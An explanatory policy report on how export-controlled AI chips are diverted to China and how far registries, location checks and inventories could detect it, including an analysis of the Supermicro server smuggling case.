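# The value of chip tracking for detecting export-control diversion

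## What are chip diversion and chip tracking?

Chip diversion means sending an export-controlled computer chip to a place, user or use other than the one the exporter lawfully declared or the government licensed. The chips at issue are the processors that train and run large AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts their export to China and some other countries on national security grounds, so buyers there have a strong reason to buy them through intermediaries. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling of Nvidia-equipped computers into China.

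Chip tracking is a loose term for any method of monitoring where exported chips are and who holds them. The methods range from simple ones, such as keeping a list of serial numbers, to technical ones, such as timing a chip's reply to a message. They produce different kinds of evidence, and much of the disagreement about tracking comes from treating them as the same.

### Controlled chips, licenses and end users

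The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces most export controls on chips, sorts chips mainly by computing power. It measures this as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The main threshold that BIS set in October 2023 is 4,800. BIS also tests computing power per unit of chip area to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. TPP can be added across chips, so 1,000 H100s have a total TPP of about 15.8 million.

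An exporter may need a license to ship a chip that crosses the threshold. A license is permission from BIS to send particular goods to a particular recipient for a stated use. Whether the exporter needs one depends on the chip, the country and the buyer, and the requirements change often. According to Faisal, Washington still allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case, while Congress is moving to bar sales there of the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes a BIS rule of November 2026 that requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to which exports of specified items need a license, wherever those parties are.

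The end user is the person or company abroad that receives and uses the chip. Freight forwarders and resellers that pass the goods on are not end users. Much diversion consists of deliberately naming the wrong end user.

The controls still apply after a chip's first sale. A "reexport" is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer" is a change of user or use inside one country; either can require a license. US rules also cover many chips that never enter the United States, because they apply to foreign-made goods produced with US technology or software. For example, they apply when a Taiwanese factory builds a server around a Taiwanese-made Nvidia chip and a Malaysian firm then sells that server to a buyer in Shenzhen.

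### Where diversion enters the supply chain

An advanced chip usually passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs the chip, and a contract manufacturer makes it. A server maker then installs it in a server, which typically holds eight GPUs. The server goes to a data center operator, directly or through one or more resellers, and the operator may use it or rent it out. Companies whose main business is renting out GPUs are called neoclouds.

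| Link in the chain | What it normally does | How diversion can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Sells chips to server makers and large cloud companies | Staff or partners ignore signs that a buyer is false |
| Server maker | Builds and sells complete servers | A buyer names a false end user on the order |
| Reseller or distributor | Sells servers on, often across borders | A shell company, with little real business, hides the true buyer; goods change direction in a third country |
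| Data center operator | Installs and runs the servers | The operator never installs them, or later removes and resells them |
| Final user | Runs software on the chips | A prohibited user rents the chips over a network, and the hardware never moves |

Transshipment is moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination. It is lawful in itself, and Singapore's port depends on it, so passing through a hub does not prove that a shipment is being diverted. A harder problem is that a chipmaker tends to have direct knowledge only of its own customer. A server may change hands three times before it reaches a data center, and each seller may have checked only the next buyer.

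The last row of the table is a different kind of problem. When a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data center, the chips stay where they are supposed to be, so tracking their location does little to identify who is using them.

### What each kind of tracking can report

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 100 servers, with 800 chips in them, and declares a data center near Kuala Lumpur as their site.

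A chip registry is a record of each chip's identity, owner and declared site, which sellers and owners update when a chip is sold or moved. It would list the 800 chips under the company's name and address, showing who should hold them. If investigators later found one of the chips in China, they could use the registry to identify the last declared owner, which is very useful when chips pass through many resellers. The registry can also expose an implausible declaration before any chip is found. For example, 100 such servers draw about a megawatt of power, more than an ordinary office's electricity supply could provide. But a registry depends on what people report, so if the company ships the servers to Shenzhen and reports nothing, the entry will still show the old address.

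A location check tests whether a working chip is near its declared site, usually by timing its reply to a trusted server. This provides evidence beyond the owner's word. However, the chip must be switched on, connected to a network and set up to reply, so the check doesn't work on servers in a crate at a port or servers whose owner has disconnected them from the internet.

In a physical inventory, an inspector visits the site, counts the machines and reads their serial numbers. This works on hardware that is switched off, and it is the only one of these methods that confirms the machine is there. The result applies only to the day of the visit. Its accuracy also depends on how carefully the inspector checks, since a label on the outside of a server does not establish which chips are inside. BIS makes such visits, which it calls end-use checks, and NVIDIA says it carries out its own "post-shipment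 verifications" at customers' sites.

A mismatch in any of these can produce an alert, which is a report that a chip failed a location check, did not respond, or does not match its registry entry. An alert is a reason to ask questions, and how strong a reason depends on the physics of the location check.

### The delay test, with numbers

Light travels through glass fiber at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip replies, and the server measures the total time. The signal has covered the distance twice, so every millisecond of round trip allows for at most 100 km between the two:

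maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply after 5 ms therefore proves that the chip is within about 500 km of the server. Kuala Lumpur is about 310 km from Singapore, so a chip there could pass this test with a Singapore server if the network is good. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and no signal can make that round trip in under about 26 ms, whatever the chip's owner does. Even Sanya, on the southern tip of Hainan island, is close to 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 ms.

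If a reply arrives after 30 ms, the formula puts the chip within 3,000 km of Singapore. That area includes Shenzhen, but also Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok and Jakarta. Indirect cable routes, router delays and processing time on the chip and its host computer all slow replies, so a chip that is legitimately in Kuala Lumpur could take 30 ms to reply over a congested link. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near Singapore, but a slow reply does not prove that it is in China.

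Using more servers can narrow down a chip's location. Each fast reply places the chip within a circle around the server, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. A trusted server in Hong Kong could in principle produce positive evidence of diversion. A 2 ms reply would put the chip within 200 km of Hong Kong, an area that includes Shenzhen and Guangzhou but no part of Malaysia. But a smuggler can easily block the message or delay the reply, although no one can make a reply arrive sooner than the distance allows. The test is therefore much better suited to helping an honest operator show that it hasn't diverted its chips than to helping an investigator prove that a dishonest one has.

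The method's precision is also limited. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that it is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, equivalent to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data center from its neighbor. Near the border between Malaysia and Singapore, even the country could be in doubt, because Johor Bahru is only about 25 km from central Singapore.

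All of this assumes that the reply comes from the chip being tracked. If any computer could answer for the chip, a smuggler could leave a cheap machine in Singapore to reply. Attestation prevents this by having the chip sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, so that the server can check the signature. The distance bound is then as trustworthy as the key. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

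### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software is the closest thing to a working chip-tracking system. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, the company presented it as a way for data center operators to monitor power use, temperature and errors. Customers could choose whether to install the software, which could read data from the chips but not change their settings. Nvidia also said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. That month, Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* described a feature that estimates a GPU's approximate location from network data and system configuration, without GPS, and could help detect unauthorized movement. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) lists communication delay as another input. The choice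 of inputs matters because an operator may be able to edit the configuration data, whereas physics constrains the delay.

By May 2026, Nvidia was offering the product, now named Fleet Intelligence, free to owners and operators of its data center GPUs. A small program on each server collects measurements from the GPU, which the GPU signs with its built-in certificate. An Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. This check, called attestation, establishes that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software offers no signed proof of identity for the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips, and this makes deception by their operators easier.

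The software was optional until November 2026. Early that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. It put current coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs, which is modest given that Nvidia's own cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands.

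Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of covered chips and no penalty for operators that refuse. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would see any of the data outside an audit. The requirement applies only to companies that present themselves to Nvidia as cloud providers, so it does not cover a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and never installs the software. Some sellers may adopt the tool voluntarily. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would do so if that helped those customers get approval for chips.

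### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of chip tracking. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser than the tagging law that politicians tend to describe. Faisal reports, for example, that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, said every chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

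The Chip Security Act, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips when they are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. It may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the definition includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the end user's approved site. Location pings are another option. On Rehman's reading, there are about four options, and Commerce can satisfy the Act by choosing any one of them. The Act also limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, which seems to rule out requiring hardware that nobody has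 built yet. How much is already feasible is disputed.

Rehman, who claims no legal experience, has two objections to this text. The first is that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so an operator who knows the date can move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrive. This seems right, and it would matter a great deal if Commerce chose inventories over pings. The second is that the deadlines are too long, and longer than in the May 2025 version, but they are maximums, and Commerce could move faster.

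The Act would become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to the bill. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last holdout. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's December 3 report that he had signaled his support for the first time. Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act on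 chip sales and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment.

As of December 4, 2026, the Act was in the defense bill but was not law, and the final text was due within days. According to Faisal's summary, Commerce would have to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the March text's choice between the two appears to have survived the negotiations. If the one-year deadline has also survived and the president signs the bill before the new year, Commerce will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

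## How much diversion happens, and how is it caught today?

Enforcement agencies already catch some chip smugglers without tracking. The value tracking could add depends on how much smuggling they miss and how long they take to find the rest. The amount they miss is very uncertain, and the high end of even the best estimates is several times the low end.

### How many chips reach China

AI chip smuggling into China seems to have started small. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that only hundreds of controlled AI chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would enter China in 2023. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a later CNAS report, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

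Grunewald and Fist simulated two smuggling routes. On one, small shell companies buy chips from resellers and pass them to vendors in China. On the other, a cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys chips in bulk and sends some of them on. They thought it 95% likely that smugglers used the shell-company route in 2024 and only 20% likely that they used the cloud route on a large scale, so the estimate depends mostly on the shell-company route. For that route, the model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 vendors, and the model allows for 38 to 150, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips a year each, which gives roughly 118,000 chips, close to the published median.

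Sales per vendor are the weakest input. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected implied an average of about 200 chips a year, the bottom of their range. They had reason to go higher, because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. But at an average of 200, the same 75 vendors would have sold only about 15,000 chips.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers a longer period and estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100e is the computing power of one H100, and a newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The median estimates for the number of chips smuggled are 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. These figures exclude chips that Chinese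 companies use remotely in other countries.

Epoch AI approached the total from two directions:

- **From the export side**, it listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It discounted these for false claims and for chips that may never have arrived, then scaled the remainder up to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. The median was 530,000.
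- **From the Chinese side**, it multiplied vendors by sales, as Grunewald and Fist had done, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the gray market. The median was 700,000.

It then blended the two simulations. The result is above the midpoint because both have long upper tails.

Scaling up from detected diversion to total diversion is the weakest step. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and authorities detect about 25% of diversion, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the plausible range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. If the true rate were 10%, the export-side estimate would be two and a half times as large.

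The three estimates also rely partly on the same vendor figures, so a large error in those figures would affect all of them. Epoch AI took most of its range for sales per vendor from Grunewald and Fist, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk projected their 2024 estimate into 2025. The export-side evidence deserves more weight because it starts from named cases, some with quantities in an indictment. It makes a total in the hundreds of thousands plausible but doesn't support a much more precise figure.

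### How much of it prosecutors have charged

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said in a joint statement on November 17, 2026, that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. The statement does not list the cases, but six published cases add up to seventeen defendants if Hao Global, a Houston company, is counted as one.

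| Case | Defendants | Approximate quantity |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Two people, August 2025 | 1,600 H100e |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Four people, November 2025 | 126 H100e |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas and New York | Three people and Hao Global, by December 2025 | 1,776 H100e believed to have reached China |
| Supermicro servers | Three people, March 2026 | Up to 141,000 H100e |
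| Order for 750 servers | Three people, March 2026 | 6,000 chips, at eight per server |
| Greg Lui, California | One person, October 2026 | 8,500 chips, inferred from the price of one order |

The quantities in H100e come from Epoch AI. The figure for the 750 servers is based on the description in *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026), and the figure for Lui is based on prices in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Most of these cases were allegations when prosecutors announced them. The exception is Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, who pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

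The total is about 153,000 H100e if we leave out the 750 servers, which may never have shipped, and treat Lui's chips as H100s. That is 23% of Epoch AI's median estimate, about 10% of the top of its range, and just over 50% of the bottom.

But the Supermicro case makes up more than 90% of that total. Its 141,000 H100e figure counts all the servers that a front company allegedly bought for $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that most of those servers went to China, but Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth there. Counting just that part reduces the charged share to about 6%. Before March 2026, the US cases in the table covered about half a percent of the median.

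The share is also near a quarter partly because Epoch AI assumed a detection rate of about a quarter when it calculated the total. Authorities know of more diversion than US prosecutors have charged. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, may have up to 111,000 H100e missing, according to Epoch AI's figures. The joint statement described a criminal investigation of the company but no charges. Singapore is also prosecuting fraud cases over Nvidia servers, and The Online Citizen's *Fourth individual charged in Singapore over fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported the fourth defendant in April.

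### How investigations began

Court papers tend to describe how agents built a case, which often differs from how they first heard of it. The clearest official account of how an investigation began concerns Megaspeed. According to the Department of Justice, Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its own monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. The department did not explain in its statement what Commerce was monitoring, which could have been customs filings, sales data, or something else.

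Operation Gatekeeper has a much fuller record, but it begins partway through the investigation. BIS agents wrote affidavits against two of the defendants (Fox, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*; O'Neill, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*). On May 10, 2025, a logistics company's representative told agents about pallets of Nvidia hardware in a New Jersey warehouse. Agents were already investigating the network by then, but neither affidavit's summary explains why. This is normal because such an affidavit only has to establish probable cause, and Fox states that his does not contain everything he knows.

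| Method | Where it appears | Did it open the case? |
|---|---|---|
| BIS monitoring | Megaspeed | Yes, in 2024 |
| Tips and informants | Gatekeeper: the logistics representative and a cooperating employee | Agents were already investigating |
| Customs and shipping records | Gatekeeper, ALX | Unclear |
| Payment records | Gatekeeper, ALX, Lui | Unclear |
| Undercover work | Gatekeeper: an agent whom the smugglers took for a thief | No, it came later |
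| Suppliers' reports | Megaspeed: Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 | No, Commerce asked after it had opened the case |
| Intelligence | No confirmed example among these cases | Unknown |

Customs evidence resembles a crude form of tracking. Investigators found at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia in ALX's export records. The payments came from others, mainly companies in Hong Kong and China, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China*. JikGuard's *Chinese nationals accused of bypassing US export controls on AI chips* (2025) adds that ALX allegedly declared false customers in Singapore. In Gatekeeper, agents searched export filings and found a series of shipments labeled as "adapters". Both searches used data the government already held. An agency could run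 them across all exporters, although false labels make the right filings harder to find.

Suppliers and intelligence agencies may have done more than the table shows. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), which announced Lui's arrest, quotes an FBI official thanking partners in government and the private sector. The private-sector help could have been a server maker's warning, but it could equally have been a bank's response to a subpoena. Prosecutors also have good reason to keep intelligence sources out of public filings.

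ALX's alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025. The Gatekeeper network had been active since at least November 2023 when agents detained its goods in May 2025. Prosecutors place Lui's conduct in 2023 and 2024, and agents arrested him in October 2026. An arrest can come long after detection, so these gaps overstate how long agencies were unaware. Still, most of the chips had probably been exported by the time anyone intervened, so an earlier warning could have been valuable even in cases that agencies eventually solved.

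### Covert trackers in selected shipments

US agencies already track some chips by hiding location devices in shipments of advanced chips and servers, as Reuters reported in August 2025. According to Outlook Business' *US Embeds Location Trackers in AI Chip Shipments to Curb Illegal Diversions*, which relays the Reuters report, some devices are as large as a smartphone and travel in the packaging, while others are small enough to hide inside a server. People in the supply chain had seen them in Dell and Supermicro shipments. BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI reportedly take part. Installing a device sometimes requires a judge's warrant and sometimes only administrative approval.

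The practice is decades old and was used earlier for goods such as aircraft parts, though Fortune (2025) describes its use for chips as relatively new. Agencies use the devices only in selected shipments under investigation, according to Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which carried the Reuters report.

The trackers' contribution to cases is mostly unknown. Outlook Business names no prosecution that depended on one. The clearest reference to them in a court record is an affidavit, in a case matching ALX, that describes conspirators warning each other to "look carefully" for trackers. Sellers in China also told Reuters that they routinely inspect diverted shipments for trackers. The devices have at least made smugglers more careful, and they may have produced evidence that prosecutors have not disclosed.

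Agents hide covert trackers only in shipments they already suspect, so the trackers help them follow leads, whereas a location check built into every chip could produce new leads. But a covert tracker works even on servers in a crate, and it can produce positive evidence that goods have crossed into China. A smuggler who finds the tracker can throw it away, though, and it may stay with the box when the chips move on. Built-in tracking is harder to remove, but it isn't secret, so smugglers know to keep the chips offline.

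### The cases that nobody caught

Prosecuted cases are a poor sample of smuggling because they include only what existing methods caught. Five of the six US cases involve a defendant or company based in the United States, where agents can search offices and make arrests. The Supermicro defendants, for example, include a US citizen, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). US agents would find far less evidence of a network run entirely from Malaysia and Shenzhen. Reporters found several brokers operating outside the United States by talking to sellers in China, and Epoch AI had to rely on those reports for that part of its list.

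Smugglers in the missing cases may also use better methods. According to an investigation by The Information, cited in Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, smugglers who heard of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put them on other machines. If the inspector accepts the numbers, the case never reaches a prosecutor. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, partly because they underestimate what smugglers can do by combining tactics.

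Some routes may not look like smuggling at first. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. As Kozlowskyj notes, Chinese firms operating in the United States may buy such chips domestically, so the first purchase needs no false export papers. Later transfers may also be lawful, depending on the recipient and the license rules.

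This bias could make a case-by-case test understate or overstate the value of tracking. Agencies solved the prosecuted cases without tracking, so the test may miss tracking's main benefit, which would be finding smugglers whom nobody suspects. But those smugglers may be more careful than the ones who got caught, and better at forging registry entries or keeping chips offline.

Random inspections would give a better sample because BIS would count chips at sites it hadn't chosen out of suspicion, but they would still miss sellers who never declared a site. Grunewald and Fist argue that location verification would also yield data on the scale of smuggling. That would work best if most honest operators' chips responded to location checks, because otherwise a count of unresponsive chips would mix smuggled chips with ones that are switched off.

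## What would tracking have revealed in the Supermicro server case?

The largest US chip-diversion case concerns about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Prosecutors' unusually detailed timeline lets us assess, date by date, what each kind of tracking would have added. Supermicro had warnings, and its compliance staff paused or reviewed sales to the buyer three times before BIS stepped in.

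### Where the case stands

Prosecutors in New York filed the indictment on March 17, 2026, and unsealed it two days later. They charged three people with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the government.

One of the three, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. He admitted the three counts from March and a fourth of conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

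Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board until March, has pleaded not guilty. His trial has been delayed from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer told the court that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena and that the company's response could help the defense (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

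Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reported in May that he, too, had pleaded not guilty. That looks like a mistake, since Constantin wrote in October that Chang had not appeared in court.

Supermicro itself is not a defendant. It has received subpoenas and inquiries from prosecutors, the Securities and Exchange Commission and BIS, according to *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026). Sun has pleaded guilty, but the allegations against Liaw and Chang are unproven, and the account below is the prosecutors' version.

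### The alleged scheme in time order

The buyer was a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. Bloomberg's unnamed sources identify it as OBON Corp., of Bangkok, which US authorities have not publicly accused of anything. According to the Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang had Company-1's executives order servers containing H100, H200 and B200 chips as if for the company's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

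Prosecutors say the conspiracy began around October 2023 and the purchases took place in 2024 and 2025. Company-1 soon accounted for $99.7 million of Supermicro's revenue, a figure that Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips*, gives for the fiscal year that ended in June 2024. Bloomberg gives nearly the same figure for that year's last quarter alone. The rapid growth led Supermicro to pause shipments in October 2024 and order an audit. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from inside the company. He also allegedly helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Shipments then resumed.

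In January 2025, the US government announced a rule that would have required licenses, starting May 13, for chip sales to many more countries, including Thailand. Liaw allegedly texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Supermicro's compliance team paused shipments again in April but soon lifted the hold. Between late April and mid-May, at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. The Trump administration scrapped the rule before it took effect.

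In August 2025, Supermicro ordered a stricter audit. Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers (non-working replicas), a job that Sun expected to need about 100 people. Sun reported afterwards that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro's compliance employee was elsewhere during the audit, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Several days later, BIS asked Supermicro to hold all shipments to Company-1. The published accounts don't explain why, but BIS presumably had some reason for suspicion other than the audit, which had gone well for the smugglers.

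In December 2025, a BIS officer came to inspect the servers. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun then allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm.

### The same dates with tracking

No chip-tracking system like those now being discussed covered these servers. Suppose that from January 2024 every buyer had to register its chips, declare their site, and have each chip respond to a location check within 90 days of delivery and every month after that. Suppose also that someone could count the servers at the declared site.

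If an eight-chip server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, Company-1 would have bought between 5,000 and 8,300 of them. Everything in the table is inferred from the dates and dollar figures in the charges, and assumes that the chips sent to China never responded to tracking requests.

| Date | Registry | Location check | Inventory by serial number | Servers not yet shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
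| End of June 2024 | A new buyer with 200 to 330 servers, needing 2 to 3 megawatts | Most servers still within their 90 days | An honest count would find servers missing | About 4,800 to 8,000 |
| October 2024, first pause | Same buyer, with leases to support its declared site | First servers overdue since August or September | A friendly auditor would report nothing wrong | At least 1,000, at most 8,000 |
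| Late April 2025, after the second pause | A surge of new entries | Servers from 2024 silent for six months or more | An honest count would find servers missing | At least 1,000 to 1,700 |
| August 2025, second audit | Entries agree with the labels | Still silent, as stored servers would be | 2,107 units, apparently in order | Few, because BIS asked for a hold within days |
| December 2025, BIS visit | Entries agree with the labels | Still silent | Labels and boxes apparently in order | None that tracking could save, with the hold in force |

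The ranges for unshipped servers are wide because prosecutors have given only a few sales figures. The June 2024 range assumes that the $99.7 million was everything Company-1 had bought by then. The upper limit for October is probably too high. Bloomberg found in trade records that OBON's imports fell steeply after the pause, so if OBON was Company-1, many of the servers had probably arrived over the summer. The lower limit for October is the $510 million that allegedly went to China the following spring.

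The first alert would probably have come in August or September 2024. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) says the alleged operation was fully under way by about May 2024. Servers delivered that month would have missed the 90-day deadline in August, and any delivered at the end of June would have missed it in late September. Supermicro's staff paused shipments in October, so tracking would have given only a month or two of extra warning.

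Tracking would have made more difference to what happened next. Leases and a friendly audit can show whether a customer has room for its servers, but not why hundreds of them have never come online. In October 2024 there could still have been an innocent explanation, such as a data center running late. How much weight that explanation deserves depends on how often honest buyers' chips don't report.

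By April 2025, that explanation would have been much weaker. The compliance team would have been deciding whether to release a very large order to a customer whose servers from the previous summer had still not responded. The May 13 deadline gave honest buyers a reason to stockpile that spring, but that would explain only the new servers. Tracking seems to have had its best chance of stopping a lot of diversion at this point, when at least $510 million, or a fifth of the total, was at stake.

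A registry alone would have revealed less, since there was no chain of resellers to trace, only one seller and one buyer of record, whose name Supermicro knew all along. The registry's power figures would have helped only later, because a site with 2 or 3 megawatts is an ordinary small data center. All the servers together would have needed 50 to 80 megawatts. An investigator could have looked for a facility that large and confirmed its electricity bills, but only if someone called the local utility instead of reading the lease.

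The smugglers might also have adapted by connecting each server in Southeast Asia, letting it respond to one check and then sending it on. Each server would have met the first deadline but missed its next monthly check. The extra step would also have slowed the smugglers down, because moving $510 million worth of servers in about three weeks would have meant installing and removing roughly 50 to 80 a day.

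It would have been cheaper to have another computer send replies in place of the missing chips. Signed replies would prevent this for the B200, but Nvidia's current software cannot get them from the H100 or H200. Liaw's alleged messages about shipping 512 B200s date from early 2025, so the servers sold in 2024 probably contained mostly the older chips. If so, the August 2024 alert would have been the easiest to suppress.

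### The staged inspection

The dummy servers were designed to pass an inspection of boxes, labels and serial numbers. A chip registry would not have helped an inspector who checked only those things. It might have made the deception more convincing, because the serial numbers on the stickers would have matched the registry's entries.

A location check would not have exposed the dummies either. The servers were supposedly in storage, where they would be switched off, so a lack of response would have been consistent with the cover story. The cover story was weak because the servers had supposedly been stored for so long. At the assumed prices, 2,107 servers cost between about $630 million and $1.05 billion, and a company should have a good reason for leaving that much equipment in boxes for months when it quickly becomes outdated.

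To detect the dummy servers, someone needed to switch one on. The replicas did not work, so the simplest version of this test requires no cryptography. An inspector chooses a box, has it opened and connects the server to power. If every server in the warehouse is a dummy, testing the first one will reveal the scheme. If only a tenth are dummies, the chance of missing them all in a random sample of 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

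Cryptography becomes useful against better decoys. A smuggler could keep some working servers near the door, or show the inspector the same working server twice under different labels. To prevent this, the inspector can have the chip sign a fresh random number and check the signature against the manufacturer's record for that chip. Relabeling a server doesn't change the key its chip signs with. The inspector also has to keep the server off any other network, or a decoy could forward the random number to the real server in China and return its signature.

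This would have been practical for a sample, but not for all 2,107 units. Running each server takes a high-capacity power supply, which a warehouse may not have, and someone who knows how to operate the server. The H100 and H200 servers could not have supplied a signature, but an inspector could still have made them run a calculation.

The inspector also has to choose which machines to test. A powered test in August 2025 would have accomplished little if the employee in charge was out enjoying himself, as prosecutors allege. Signed replies sent directly to an outside server avoid that problem, but the machines have to be online, and these were supposedly in boxes.

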